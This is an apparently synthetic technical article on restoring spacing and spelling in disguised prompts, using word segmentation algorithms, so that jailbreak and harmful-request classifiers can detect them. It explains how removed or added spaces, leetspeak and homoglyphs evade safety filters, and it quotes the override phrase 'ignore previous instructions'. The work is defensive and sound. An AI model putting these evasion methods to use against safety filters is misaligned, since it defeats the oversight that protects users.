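# Word segmentation for recovering disguised text in jailbreak and harmful-request detection

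## Why a safety filter can miss a request that the model understands

Word segmentation is the task of splitting a string of characters into the most likely sequence of words. For example, "cheappillsonline" should become "cheap pills online". Security researchers have used the technique for more than a decade on web addresses, which run words together. A newer use is screening requests to language models. Some people disguise harmful requests by changing the spelling or spacing, so that the safety filter fails to recognise the request but the model still understands it. Text disguised this way is called obfuscated text. Restoring its ordinary wording before filtering is a form of normalisation, which means rewriting text into a standard form before another program reads it.

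### What a safety classifier checks

A safety classifier is a model that labels a prompt as harmful or harmless, either before or while the model it protects, called the target model, answers. In the simplest arrangement, the target model receives the prompt only if the classifier labels it harmless. Anthropic uses a more elaborate system for its Claude Fable models. According to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, classifiers check every user request, along with the files, search results and other material that the model takes in. A flagged request either stops there or goes to a less capable model.

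Classifiers are often much smaller than the models they guard, because they have to run on all the traffic. The guarded models commonly have billions of parameters. Meta's documentation page *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* lists two free classifiers, one with 86 million parameters and one with 22 million. The smaller one takes about 19 milliseconds to label a passage on a data-centre chip.

Classifiers also differ in what they look for. A harmful request asks for something the model should not provide, however it is worded. A jailbreak is an instruction meant to override a model's safety features. A prompt injection places instructions in outside material, such as a web page, so that a model reading it carries them out. The last two definitions follow Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*.

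Meta's classifiers flag attempts to override earlier instructions whether or not the request is harmful, so catching a plainly worded harmful request requires a separate content filter. *Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026), by contrast, presents a Polish classifier for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. Much of its synthetic training data consists of harmful requests in the style of a jailbreak. The paper makes no claim about prompt injection, and a search of the 26,248 training texts for phrases like "ignore previous instructions" found only three. Altered spelling can hide any of these inputs, and the repair is the same for all of them.

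### How a tokeniser cuts up a sentence

Before the classifier or the target model processes a text, a tokeniser cuts it into pieces, called tokens, and replaces each with a number, so neither model works on letters directly. The tokeniser's vocabulary is usually built by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes, merges the pair that occurs most often side by side in a large body of text, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the desired size, now often between 100,000 and 300,000 units. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare strings are split into several short ones.

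A typical tokeniser splits "What is natural gas?" into five tokens: "What", " is", " natural", " gas" and the question mark. The space before a word is part of its token, so removing the spaces changes the tokens. *Say Anything but This* (2026) gives the example of "February", which has one token with a leading space and another without. In Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, the token for "is" has the number 374 with a leading space and 285 without one, according to *ICL CIPHERS* (2025).

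When the spaces are removed, as in "Whatisnaturalgas?", the tokeniser can no longer use the tokens " is", " natural" and " gas", because each begins with a space. It has to cover the string with other pieces, which need not follow the word boundaries. One piece could well be "isn", which joins "is" to the first letter of "natural". Putting a space between all the letters instead turns the question into about seventeen tokens, nearly all of them single letters.

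A person can work out all three versions, but a classifier trained on ordinary sentences receives the second and third as sequences of numbers that it rarely saw in training. Whatever it learned about the token " gas" does not automatically apply to "g", "a" and "s". Substituted letters have a similar effect. The catalogue *perturber* (2026), which lists text changes that preserve meaning, explains that look-alike letters leave a word looking the same to the reader but give the model different character codes and tokens.

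Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, shifted every letter of a 613-character English passage three places along the alphabet. OpenAI's GPT-4o tokeniser produced 128 tokens for the original and 294 for the shifted version, which had the same number of characters.

### The reading gap

Unfamiliar tokens are dangerous when the target model can read a request that the classifier cannot. Here, "read" means only that a model's output still depends on the meaning of the text. If the target model cannot read the request either, it gives no useful answer, even if the classifier lets the request through.

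Large models read broken-up text fairly well. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) fed multiple-choice questions to three open models one character at a time. Gemma-2-9B lost 3.5 to 7.8 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the question set, and Qwen2.5-7B lost 2.3 to 9.1. Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest, lost more than 30 points on every set.

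To find the mechanism, the team also compared the models' internal states with the vectors that stand for whole tokens. Many of the original tokens had reappeared, up to about 97% in Gemma and a little over half in Qwen. Much of this reassembly happens through attention between characters of the same word in the early layers. When the researchers subtracted the recovered words from the internal states, starting from those layers, accuracy fell sharply. So the models in effect rebuild the words and then answer from the rebuilt version.

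Yang and colleagues changed only how the tokeniser cut the text. In *The Text Uncanny Valley*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026) inserted spaces into 500 school mathematics problems at eleven levels, from no added spaces to a space between every two letters. At the highest level, the gaps within words look the same as the gaps between words. GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Haiku, both models from 2025, scored close to their best at every level. Gemini 3.0 Flash did worse at the middle levels, then recovered as spaces filled the remaining gaps.

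That dip in the middle was more general on a harder task, in which the models had to spot missing lines by comparing two versions of a long document. All three tended to do worst with partly broken words, such as "int er nation al", and better again with fully separated letters. Tong and colleagues suspect that a model handles text either word by word or letter by letter, and that partly broken text suits neither, though the evidence for this is indirect. The mathematics result is probably more relevant to a safety filter, because a harmful request can also be short and need no line-by-line comparison. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) examines whether models write out a clean version before they answer.

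Disguising a request can make the model's answers worse. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 74% to as low as 32% under some jailbreak methods. Those methods were more elaborate than removing a few spaces, though, and the size of the drop varied considerably between them.

Classifiers have a worse record with disguised text. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) has separate tests for hateful sentences with missing word boundaries, with spaces between letters, and with digits in place of letters. Perspective, a commercial classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, recognised 98.6% of plainly worded expressions of hatred, but 80.1% with missing boundaries, 74.0% with added spaces and 68.2% with digits. The better of two research classifiers caught only 43.9% of the sentences with added spaces. The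 missing-boundary test is mild, since its published example drops only one space.

Those systems are old, but the weakness persists. On a Polish version of the same tests, Górski and colleagues' classifier correctly classified 41% of the hateful sentences with added spaces, compared with 54% of hateful sentences overall. They attribute these failures to spacing, look-alike letters and digit substitutions, which disrupt tokenisation without changing the meaning.

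Unfamiliar spelling also causes false positives, where the classifier flags harmless text as harmful. On a Russian test set, the classifier in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) wrongly flagged 69 of 4,234 clean harmless requests (1.6%), but 500 of 3,599 harmless requests with altered text (almost 14%). The alterations included changes such as informal rewriting, so spelling and spacing cannot account for all of the increase.

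One plausible reason the classifier understands disguised text less well than the target model is its smaller size. The smallest model in Yang and colleagues' experiment performed poorly, which fits this explanation, although the three models differ in other ways. Zychlinski and Kainan suggest that the classifier may also have learned from different data than the target model did. An operator also can't rely on the target model to refuse what the classifier lets through. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob, 2026) shows that a model can understand unusually tokenised text without its safety training carrying over to that text.

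There are several ways to narrow the gap. Meta changed the tokeniser of its classifiers to resist inserted spaces and fragmented words. Górski and colleagues added misspelled and substituted text to their training data. Anthropic uses a probe, a very small classifier that works on the target model's internal activations, and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger check. The probe is useful here because the target model has already processed the disguised text. But a business renting the model over the internet does not normally have the internal access that a probe requires. Normalisation requires much less because it changes the text and leaves both models as they are.

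### Three disguises, and some that need other tools

Three kinds of disguise are within reach of word segmentation and the repairs that go with it. The phrase "cheap pills online" can serve as the example for each:

- Missing spaces: "cheappillsonline". All the letters are there, in order, and only the boundaries have gone.
- Added spaces: "c h e a p p i l l s o n l i n e". Closing the gaps gives "cheappillsonline", which then needs splitting. Sometimes the spaces break up only part of a word, as in "int er nation al".
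- Substituted letters: "ch3ap p1lls". This is leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits or symbols. A homoglyph, a character that looks like another, does the same job less visibly, as when a Cyrillic "а" replaces the Latin "a".

People can combine them, and a string such as "ch3app1lls" needs both its letters and its boundary back.

In each case, most of the original word remains in its original order, so a program can match it against a word list. Segmentation doesn't help with paraphrase or translation. "Inexpensive tablets from a website" means much the same as the example but is already spaced correctly, as a Spanish translation would be. A classifier has to handle these using what it has learned about meaning.

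Word segmentation cannot recover encoded text on its own. Base64, a standard way of writing data as plain characters, turns "cheap" into "Y2hlYXA=", and only a Base64 decoder can recover the word. Shifting each letter by three places gives "fkhds", which a segmenter cannot use until another program reverses the shift. Zychlinski and Kainan list leetspeak together with these encodings, which makes sense for their purpose of detecting odd-looking text. For repair, leetspeak should be treated separately, because "ch3ap" still has four of its five letters in place. Segmentation also doesn't help when a request is split into innocent-looking fragments for the target model to assemble, a method that Anthropic found its earlier classifiers vulnerable to.

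### From domain labels to prompts

Word segmentation came to security work through domain names. A domain label is one dot-separated part of a domain name, like "example" in example.com. Labels contain letters, digits and hyphens but no spaces, so finding the words in a label means splitting it first.

In *Breaking Bad*, Wang and Shirley (2015) split 291,623 domain names into words to predict which were malicious. The names came mostly from traffic on an American mobile network. Every name was different, and a classifier cannot learn anything general from a string that appears only once. Splitting the names produced words that different names shared. "Cheap", "pills", "meds" and "pharmacy" were all among the words most strongly tied to malicious sites, and adding the words improved the predictions. A safety classifier has the same difficulty with "cheappillsonline" in a prompt, because its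 training data may contain "cheap" and "pills" thousands of times but never the joined string.

Domain names differ from prompts in length, content and how often they need splitting. The names in Wang and Shirley's data averaged 11.5 characters and 2.34 words, and most commonly had two words. A prompt may be a single line or many pages, and may include computer code, web addresses and people's names. More importantly, every domain label of more than one word needs splitting, whereas most prompts are already well spaced. Splitting the label "nowhere" into "now here" is a poor guess about a string that offered no other clue, but the same split in a correctly typed sentence damages text that the classifier could already process correctly.

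Even rare errors add up over ordinary traffic. In one month of use on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's newer classifiers refused 0.05% of harmless queries, or one in 2,000. If a repair step caused one more wrongful refusal per 1,000 harmless queries, that rate would triple to 0.15%.

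## Splitting run-together text into words

A string of n characters has n − 1 gaps between characters, and each gap either is a word boundary or isn't, so there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible splits. "Cheappillsonline" has 16 letters and therefore 32,768 splits, nearly all of them nonsense such as "che appi llson line". A segmenter, the program that does the splitting, needs a way to score splits and a way to find the best-scoring one without trying them all.

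The usual method does both in a few lines of code. Its best-known version comes from Peter Norvig's *Natural Language Corpus Data* (2009), a book chapter with published code and word counts.

### Scoring a split by word frequency

A split's score is the product of the probabilities of its words, and a word's probability is its share of a large body of text:

```
P(w) = count(w) / N
score(w1, w2, ..., wk) = P(w1) × P(w2) × ... × P(wk)
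```

Norvig's counts come from public web pages, in a data set that Google released in 2006. Google Research's *All Our N-gram are Belong to You* puts its size, N, at 1,024,908,267,229 words. Norvig cut the list to the third of a million most frequent words, all in lower case. These six entries are enough for the running example:

| Word | Count | Probability | Logarithm (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
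| cheap | 97,049,762 | 0.0000947 | −4.02 |
| pills | 13,767,091 | 0.0000134 | −4.87 |
| online | 601,317,059 | 0.000587 | −3.23 |
| son | 58,094,311 | 0.0000567 | −4.25 |
| line | 280,009,597 | 0.000273 | −3.56 |
| on | 3,750,423,199 | 0.00366 | −2.44 |

Multiplying the first three probabilities gives "cheap pills online" a score of 7.5 × 10⁻¹³. The alternative split "cheap pill son line" also consists entirely of real words. "Pill" ranks below "pills" in Norvig's table, so using the count of "pills" for both can only raise the alternative's score. Even then, the alternative scores 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁷, about 38,000 times lower, because it has two words, "son" and "line", in place of the single common word "online".

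Multiplying word frequencies favours splits with few words. Even "the", the most frequent word in the table, makes up only 2.3% of the text, so each additional word divides the score by at least 44. This is why "cheap pills on line" scores 587 times lower than "cheap pills online", although "on" and "line" are both very common.

The formula ignores word order, so "United states of america" and "states america of united" get the same score, as the blog post *A First Look at Google's N-Gram Corpus* points out. This matters little here because a segmenter never reorders letters.

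### Finding the best split

The score of "cheap" doesn't depend on how the remaining letters, "pillsonline", are split. So the best split of "pillsonline" on its own is also the best one to put after "cheap", and the program can discard the others. The same is true of every suffix (a stretch of letters that runs to the end of the string), and a 16-letter string has only 16 of them. This approach, called dynamic programming, solves each smaller problem once and stores the answer for reuse.

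Let best(i) be the score of the best split of the text from position i to the end, counting positions from 0. Let s[i..j] be the characters from position i up to, but not including, position j, and let L be the longest word allowed. Then:

```
best(n) = 0
best(i) = the largest value of  log P(s[i..j]) + best(j)
          for j from i+1 to min(i+L, n)
```

A program can fill in these values from the end of the string to the beginning, noting where each best first word stops:

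```
best[n] = 0
for i from n-1 down to 0:
    best[i] = minus infinity
    for j from i+1 to min(i+L, n):
        score = log P(s[i..j]) + best[j]
        if score > best[i]:
            best[i] = score
            next[i] = j

i = 0
while i < n:
    output s[i..next[i]]
    i = next[i]
```

On "cheappillsonline", the loop reaches "line" early and stores −3.56. Two letters further back, it compares "online" (−3.23) with "on" plus "line" (−6.00) and keeps the single word. At "sonline", "son" plus "line" scores −7.81, but "s" plus "online" scores −6.49 because the table lists "s" as a very common word, presumably from possessives. The program therefore discards "son line" before it reaches "pill". At "pillsonline", "pills" plus "online" scores −8.10, while "pill" plus "s online" scores −11.36 at best. Adding "cheap" to "pills online" brings the total to about −12.1.

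The inner loop runs at most L times for each position, so segmentation takes at most n × L look-ups in the word table. "Cheappillsonline" needs 136 look-ups. Norvig's code sets L to 20, so a string of 200 letters needs 3,810 look-ups, even though the number of possible splits has 60 digits. Norvig's function works from the front of the string and calls itself on the remainder after each possible first word, but it stores every answer and reaches the same result.

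The pseudocode adds logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities. This gives the same ranking, since log(ab) = log a + log b, but keeps the scores from rounding to zero. Standard floating-point arithmetic cannot represent positive numbers below about 10⁻³²⁴. Ordinary words have probabilities around 10⁻⁴, so the product rounds to zero after about eighty words, which a prompt can easily contain, and all splits then tie.

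### The penalty for unknown words

An out-of-vocabulary word, one missing from the segmenter's word list, has a count of zero. Giving it a probability of zero would rule out every split that contains it, including the correct ones, so the segmenter has to assign it a nonzero probability. The simplest choice is to treat every unknown string as if it had appeared once, which gives it a probability of 1/N.

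*A First Look at Google's N-Gram Corpus* tried this first. Its segmenter split "himyname" correctly but left "himynameis" whole. The log probability was −11.77 for the unsplit string and −11.88 for "hi my name is", which made the wrong answer about 1.3 times as probable. "Cheappillsonline" has the same problem. With Google's total as N, the unsplit string has a probability of 1/N, or 9.8 × 10⁻¹³, slightly more than the 7.5 × 10⁻¹³ for "cheap pills online", so the program would return the string unchanged.

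An unknown string lowers the probability of a split by about twelve powers of ten whatever its length, while each real word lowers it by around four. As a result, when the text contains about three or more words, leaving it unsplit often scores as the most probable option. This is one of the worst ways for a safety filter to fail, because the longest run-together requests would be most likely to stay hidden.

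Norvig's remedy is to make unknown strings less probable as they get longer:

```
P(unknown w) = 10 / (N × 10^length(w))
```

A single unknown letter gets a probability of 1/N, and each added letter divides that by ten, so an unknown five-letter string gets a ten-thousandth of 1/N. The probability of the unsplit "cheappillsonline" falls to 9.8 × 10⁻²⁸, and "cheap pills online" is now nearly 10¹⁵ times as probable.

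Some penalty of this kind makes sense because most long strings of letters are not words. *A First Look at Google's N-Gram Corpus* measured the share of possible strings of each length that appear in Norvig's table. The share is 100% for one and two letters, 74% for three, 6.8% for four and 0.34% for five. The post describes the decline as roughly tenfold per letter, but its own figures fall faster, by a factor of twenty from four letters to five and more than forty from thirteen to fourteen. Norvig's factor of ten is therefore a rather lenient round number, which has the advantage of leaving more unlisted names in one piece.

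The post's segmenter used a similar penalty, starting after the second letter, and split "wheninthecourseofhumanevents" correctly. It made only one mistake in about 200 letters of an encyclopaedia article on a lung disease, dividing "panbronchiolitis" into "pan" and "bronchiolitis". Names, slang and other languages cause more serious problems.

### When the table lists the wrong thing

The opposite problem is a string that should be split but is listed in the table as a word. Norvig's counts come from web text, typos included, and the last entries in the table include "goolld" and "googook", each with 12,711 occurrences. The table can also include run-together phrases. The segmenter in *A First Look at Google's N-Gram Corpus* left "helloworld" whole because the joined form was common enough on web pages to outscore "hello" and "world".

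Under single-word scoring, the segmenter keeps a listed string whole if its count is greater than c₁ × c₂ / N, where c₁ and c₂ are the counts of its two parts. This threshold is about 13,900 occurrences in a trillion words for "hello" and "world", but only about 1,300 for "cheap" and "pills", which is well below the smallest count in the table. The segmenter would therefore never split "cheappills" if the table included it. Someone building a filter could reduce this risk by checking the table against an ordinary dictionary and removing joined phrases.

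The same threshold keeps real words whole if they are frequent enough. "Nowhere" needs about 382,000 occurrences to avoid being split into "now here", and an everyday word should easily exceed that. "Atone" needs about 2.2 million because "at" and "one" are so frequent. It is a rare verb and probably falls short, in which case the segmenter splits it into "at one". Any rare word made of common pieces is at risk, which matters for a filter because a harmful request may depend on one unusual technical term.

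### Scoring pairs of words

A segmenter that uses only single-word counts ignores which words go together. It splits "bythesea" into "by these a" because "these" and "a" are both so common that "these a" scores 3.5 times higher than "the sea".

Scoring word pairs, or bigrams, corrects many of these errors. Each word's probability now depends on the word v before it:

```
P(w | v) = count(v w) / count(v)     if the table lists the pair
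P(w | v) = P(w)                      otherwise
```

The pair counts come from the same Google data. "In" occurs about 8.5 billion times and "in the" about 1.6 billion times, so "the" has a probability of 19% after "in", compared with 2.3% overall.

For a string of just two words, P(v) × P(w | v) simplifies to count(v w)/N, because it equals count(v)/N times count(v w)/count(v). The segmenter therefore compares how often each pair occurs, whereas single-word scoring estimates how often the words would appear together by chance. "Helloworld" stays whole only if people write it joined more often than they write "hello world". Similarly, "thesea" becomes "the sea" if that pair is more frequent than "these a".

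The second line of the rule overrates odd word combinations. If "these a" is too rare to be in the pair table, the program falls back on single-word probabilities, which score it as highly as a listed pair with 4.8 million occurrences. "The sea" still scores higher as long as at least one in thirteen uses of "sea" follows "the", which seems a safe assumption. But the program uses the fallback often, because *english bigrams*, a packaged copy of Norvig's pair table, has 286,357 rows, while a third of a million words could form more than 100 billion pairs. Larger systems use smoothing, which adjusts the estimates for missing combinations more carefully.

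Using word pairs also makes the search somewhat slower. The best split of "online" may now depend on whether "pills" or "pill" came before it, so the program has to store an answer for every combination of position and previous word. The number of look-ups rises from at most n × L to at most n × L². For a 200-letter string and a 20-letter limit on word length, that is under 80,000 look-ups, which is still a small job for a computer.

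Developers can use the Python library WordSegment instead of writing their own code. It packages Norvig's method with 333,000 words and 250,000 word pairs, and allows words of up to 24 letters (Jenks, 2018, *Python Word Segmentation*). It turns "thisisatest" into "this is a test".

WordSegment first converts text to lowercase and removes punctuation and spaces. In one of Jenks's examples, it reduces the properly spaced sentence "She said, 'Python rocks!'" to "shesaidpythonrocks" and then splits it correctly. On a long, correctly typed prompt, though, the library would discard every reliable word boundary and have to guess where it was, so a filter should pass it only the strings that appear to need splitting.

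### Other ways to place the boundaries

#### Greedy longest match

The simplest segmenter needs a word list but no word counts. It takes the longest dictionary word at the start of the text, then repeats this on what remains. This is very fast, and it splits "cheappillsonline" correctly because "cheap", "pills" and "online" are each the longest dictionary word at their position.

The weakness of longest match is that it never revises a choice. With an ordinary English dictionary, it splits "themenu" into "theme" and leaves "nu". Norvig's method compares complete splits and scores "the menu" more than 3,000 times higher than "theme nu". Longest match turns "thesea" into "these a" again, because "these" is longer than "the". In "lovesnails", an example from *A First Look at Google's N-Gram Corpus*, it takes "loves" and never tries "love snails", even if the writer meant that. A bigger word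 list doesn't necessarily help, because every joined phrase or long typing error on the list is another string the program can match by mistake.

#### N-gram models

An n-gram is a sequence of n words or characters, so the single-word and word-pair methods use n-grams of one and two words. Microsoft's Word Breaker, which Wang, Thrasher and Hsu (2011) describe in *Web Scale NLP*, extends this to three words. It uses beam search, which moves through the text from left to right and keeps a limited number of the best partial splits instead of storing an answer for every suffix. This reduces computation when the score depends on several earlier words, but the search can discard the correct split if it scores poorly at first.

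Word Breaker needs a very large amount of text, preferably of the right kind. Wang and colleagues built models from page titles, page bodies, link text and search queries. Titles worked best for splitting web addresses, and a three-word model built from them reached 97.18% accuracy without special rules. Rules proposed by earlier researchers helped when the model was weak or built from the wrong kind of text, but they often made the title model worse. Prompts are usually more like sentences than titles, so a different source may well work best for a safety filter.

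Word-based models have trouble with unfamiliar spellings. In *Comparing Neural- and N-Gram-Based Language Models for Word Segmentation*, Doval and Gómez-Rodríguez (2018) explain that a model may know "hi" but not "hii", and could therefore split "hiitheeere" into "hii thee ere". They also expect Word Breaker to prefer "mom s day" to "moms day", because the apostrophe in "mom's" became a space in its training data.

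Their own system uses a character-level language model, which treats a space as a character and estimates how likely each character is given those before it. The system tries a word boundary wherever a space is likely enough and uses beam search to keep the best candidates. It relies on character sequences rather than a fixed word list, and a strange spelling still shares most of those sequences with the normal one.

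Doval and Gómez-Rodríguez ran WordSegment, Word Breaker and two versions of their system on English news and English tweets. A line counted as correct only if every boundary in it was right:

| System | News lines fully correct | Tweets fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| WordSegment | 86.6% | 54.2% |
| Word Breaker | 88.7% | 62.6% |
| Character model, sequences of 10 | 91.4% | 75.7% |
| Character model, largest neural network | 92.2% | 78.1% |

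The researchers retrained WordSegment on the same news and tweets as their own models, so its results reflect its method rather than the word counts that come with the library. Word Breaker used Microsoft's data. Its task was slightly easier because it handles only plain letters and digits, so the researchers removed other characters from its test text.

Whole-line scoring is strict. English news lines in the development data averaged 20 words, so 86.6% would correspond to about 99.3% of words being right if the errors were independent. A safety classifier also often doesn't need a perfectly segmented line, because one misplaced boundary may make no difference if the segmenter restores the important words. The drop in accuracy on tweets is more worrying, because people who disguise requests are unlikely to write in the style of news reports.

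The neural network performed slightly better but was much slower. It took 8,235 seconds on the English development data, even with a graphics processor, while the model based on sequences of ten characters took 87 seconds. That extra time would be hard to justify in a filter that has to check all traffic.

#### Neural taggers

A neural tagger splits text by labelling each character B if it begins a word and I if it is inside one, so "cheappills" should come out as BIIIIBIIII. *Semi-supervised URL Segmentation with Recurrent Neural Networks Pre-trained on Knowledge Graph Entities* (Zhang, Ro and Sproat, 2020) describes one built at Google for domain names. One part of the network reads the string forwards and another reads it backwards, so each tag can depend on the characters on both sides. A third part assigns the tags in order, taking the previous tag into account.

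A tagger learns from strings with known word boundaries, which are scarce. Zhang and colleagues used domain names that people had written with capitals, such as "DisneylandNews", in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Human workers corrected the splits, and the researchers then converted names to lower case so that capitals would not reveal the boundaries. This produced about 17,600 training examples. On lower-case test names from the same source, the tagger split 63.64% completely correctly.

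To get more training data, the team ran together the words in over 200 million names of people, places and other things from Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of facts. A tagger trained on these alone reached 75.81%, and further training on the real domain names raised this to 85.21%. Search queries and web documents didn't help as much as the names, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding that the style of the text matters. Zhang and colleagues' 85% and Word Breaker's 97% come from different test sets, so they don't show which system is better.

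Taggers make a different kind of mistake from dictionary methods. Before the extra training, this one divided "planetearth" into "plane tearth" and "mensweekly" into "men sweekly". It never looks words up, so it can produce non-words like "tearth", which Norvig's method would penalize heavily. The extra training fixed both cases, but other errors remained, such as "justa film junkie". Some of the remaining errors were differences in convention that would hardly affect a safety classifier. For example, "Bulk Seo Tools" counted as wrong because the reference answers write SEO as three separate letters.

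Zhang and colleagues also show that capitals can be useful. On one set of names written with capitals, splitting wherever the case changed was right 92.55% of the time. A segmenter that first converts everything to lower case, as WordSegment does, loses this clue. It could easily split text like "CheapPillsOnline" at the capitals and use word counts for the rest.

### Keeping more than one split

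A segmenter usually returns only its highest-scoring split, but a safety filter has good reason to keep several. The score measures how common the words are, which has little to do with whether the request is harmful, so the split that reveals the harm may rank second. If "atone" were the word that gave a request away, a filter given only "at one" would miss it. People who disguise requests can also try different phrases, and they need only one that the segmenter splits incorrectly.

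The algorithm needs a small change to find the k best splits. For each suffix, the program stores the k highest-scoring splits instead of one. At each position, it combines every possible first word with each stored split of the remaining letters, then keeps the top k results. These lists are enough because a split that ranks below k others for its suffix will still rank below them after the same first word is added. The work grows roughly in proportion to k, but the number of table look-ups stays the same. Doval and Gómez-Rodríguez's beam search can also return several results because it already keeps many candidates.

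Sending all of them to the classifier every time would be wasteful. Each additional reading means another run of the classifier and another chance of a false positive. The score margin, meaning the gap between the best split and the next, helps to decide how many are worth checking. Here are the leading candidates for two of the strings above, with single-word scoring:

| String | Best split | Next split considered | Ratio of scores |
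|---|---|---|---|
| cheappillsonline | cheap pills online | cheap pills on line | 587 to 1 |
| thesea | these a | the sea | 3.5 to 1 |

In the first case, the filter can reasonably forward a single reading, because the runner-up contains the same telling words. In the second, the scores convert to shares of about 78% and 22%, and the correct split has the smaller share. These shares are only as reliable as the word counts behind them, so an operator would have to choose the cut-off by testing it on real prompts. The list should also include the unsplit string, with its own score, because sometimes the text should be left alone.

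The best split can lead by a wide margin and still be a poor one, as when the string is a serial number or a password. Dividing the total log score by the number of letters gives a rough check. "Cheap pills online" scores about −0.76 per letter, while a 16-letter string with no recognisable words scores around −27 in total under Norvig's penalty, or −1.7 per letter. A string that scores this low probably either isn't run-together English or has had more than its spacing changed.

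## Rejoining letters separated by spaces

A segmenter adds missing spaces, but text such as "c h e a p p i l l s o n l i n e" has too many. A program first finds the run of single characters and joins them into "cheappillsonline". The segmenter then splits this string into words, as it would any other run-together text.

### Finding and joining the letters

Single letters rarely appear side by side in ordinary English prose. The only common one-letter words are "a" and "I", and even a phrase like "the vitamin C I bought" has just two single letters in a row. A run of three or more is a reasonable signal that a word has been split up with spaces. A one-line rule in M-Arjun's *SpamShield / utils.py*, part of a small spam filter, uses this threshold and deletes the spaces from any such run.

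*Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation* (Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and colleagues, 2022) describes a fuller rule for Facebook posts. The rule first joins neighbouring single characters throughout the post, then checks each remaining word for marks between the letters, like the hyphens in "t-e-x-t". The stated test is whether at least half of the word's characters are neither letters nor digits. Taken literally, this would miss "t-e-x-t" itself, because only three of its seven characters are hyphens. Checking directly for alternating letters and marks avoids the problem.

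Some separators are invisible. A zero-width space takes up no room on the screen, but a program still treats it as a character between two letters. *All You Need is "Leet"* (2025), a study of hate-speech filters, recommends deleting all such characters. Deleting them is safe for English, but Persian spelling uses a zero-width character inside ordinary words.

Joining letters is often not enough, even when only one word has extra spaces. In "I want a c h e a p pill", the run of single letters begins with the real word "a", so joining produces "acheap". A segmenter must then split this into "a cheap". Bhalerao and colleagues' rule does not include this segmentation step.

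Their rule still helped considerably. The team trained classifiers to find "engagement bait", posts that ask for likes or comments, and then disguised the words in the test posts. The scores below are AUC values, which measure the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen bait post above a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Classifier | Original posts | Disguised posts | Disguised posts after repair |
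|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, a small language model | 0.713 | 0.612 | 0.649 |
| FastText, which uses short letter sequences | 0.790 | 0.635 | 0.751 |
| FastText, with half its training posts disguised | 0.786 | 0.649 | 0.750 |

The repair recovered about three-quarters of the loss for ordinary FastText, but little more than a third for BERT. Training on disguised posts helped far less than repairing the text. The repair also did not hurt performance on the original posts, where FastText scored 0.792 with it and 0.790 without it.

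These results reflect the combined effect of joining letters and replacing look-alike characters. The researchers randomly gave each word longer than two letters one of ten disguises, but designed their two rules for only five of the ten.

### Wider gaps and equal gaps

Sometimes the person who spaced out the letters left a wider gap between words:

```
c h e a p   p i l l s   o n l i n e
```

In "c h e a p   p i l l s   o n l i n e", 13 gaps are one space wide and two are three spaces wide. The program can treat the most common separator as the one inside words and any other as a word boundary. It joins the letters across the narrow gaps, splits words at the wide ones, and gets "cheap pills online" without guessing. The same rule works for "c.h.e.a.p p.i.l.l.s o.n.l.i.n.e", where dots separate the letters and spaces separate the words.

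The program has to measure the gaps before any other step shortens them. The joining rule in M-Arjun's code only crosses single spaces, so it would preserve the wide gaps. But an earlier line reduces any character repeated three or more times to one, so that "freeeeee" becomes "fre". That line also applies to spaces, so all 15 gaps are the same width by the time the joining rule runs. *textguard*, a Python package for cleaning text before it reaches a language model, also collapses whitespace in its default cleaning mode.

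With equal gaps, the spacing contains no information about where the words end:

```
c h e a p p i l l s o n l i n e
```

Joining the spaced letters gives "cheappillsonline", which the segmenter correctly splits into "cheap pills online". But when it scores each word separately, it turns "t h e s e a" into "these a" instead of "the sea". A wider gap after "t h e" would have prevented this mistake.

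*All You Need is "Leet"* proposes a simpler splitter for text without spaces that only checks whether a string can be divided into dictionary words. According to the paper, this can produce several reconstructions of the same sentence. A plain dictionary provides no basis for choosing between them, whereas word frequencies can at least be used to rank them.

### Words broken into fragments

A rule that matches single letters misses "che ap pil ls onl ine" because every fragment has two or three letters. Matching all short words would not work either, because ordinary English has many of them.

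Bhalerao and colleagues relied on their word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a classifier, to handle this kind of spacing. They measured how close the average embedding of a word's fragments came to the embedding of the whole word, on a scale where 1 is the typical distance between two unrelated words. Their own method scored 1.036 on dictionary words, so the fragments were no closer to the original than a random word would be. FastText did better, at 0.391. They suggest combining neighbouring words as future work.

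A crude solution is to remove every space. *All You Need is "Love"* (2018), another study of hate-speech filters, tried this against words broken in two. It removed the spaces from both the training and test data, so added spaces had no effect. This works only for classifiers that process individual characters, and it discards the information in the real spaces. For other classifiers, a segmenter has to restore the word boundaries.

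Removing all the spaces and segmenting again repairs "che ap pil ls onl ine", but it also turns "walk by the sea" into "walkbythesea", which single-word scoring may well split as "walk by these a". In Doval and Gómez-Rodríguez's tests, WordSegment made at least one mistake in nearly half of the tweets. A filter that did this to every prompt would damage a lot of text that was already fine.

A gentler method treats the typed spaces as evidence. The segmenter may remove a space, but each removal lowers the score:

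```
score = sum of log P(word) − 3 × (number of typed spaces removed)
```

With logarithms to base 10, the 3 means that removing a space has to make the words at least 1,000 times more probable. An operator would adjust this number by testing it on real prompts. Here is what it does in three cases:

- "The sea" stays as typed. "These a" scores 3.5 times higher on word frequency, but it requires removing the space after "the", which leaves it about 290 times behind.
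- "Pil ls" becomes "pills". The joined word scores −4.87 − 3 = −7.87. The fragments could match that only if each made up about one word in 8,600 on average, and both are surely much rarer.
- "On line" stays in two pieces, narrowly. It scores −6.00, while "online" scores −3.23 − 3 = −6.23.

The method is weakest in the third case, because it can leave fragments separate when they are themselves common words. When the scores are this close, it would help to keep the second-highest-scoring segmentation as another candidate.

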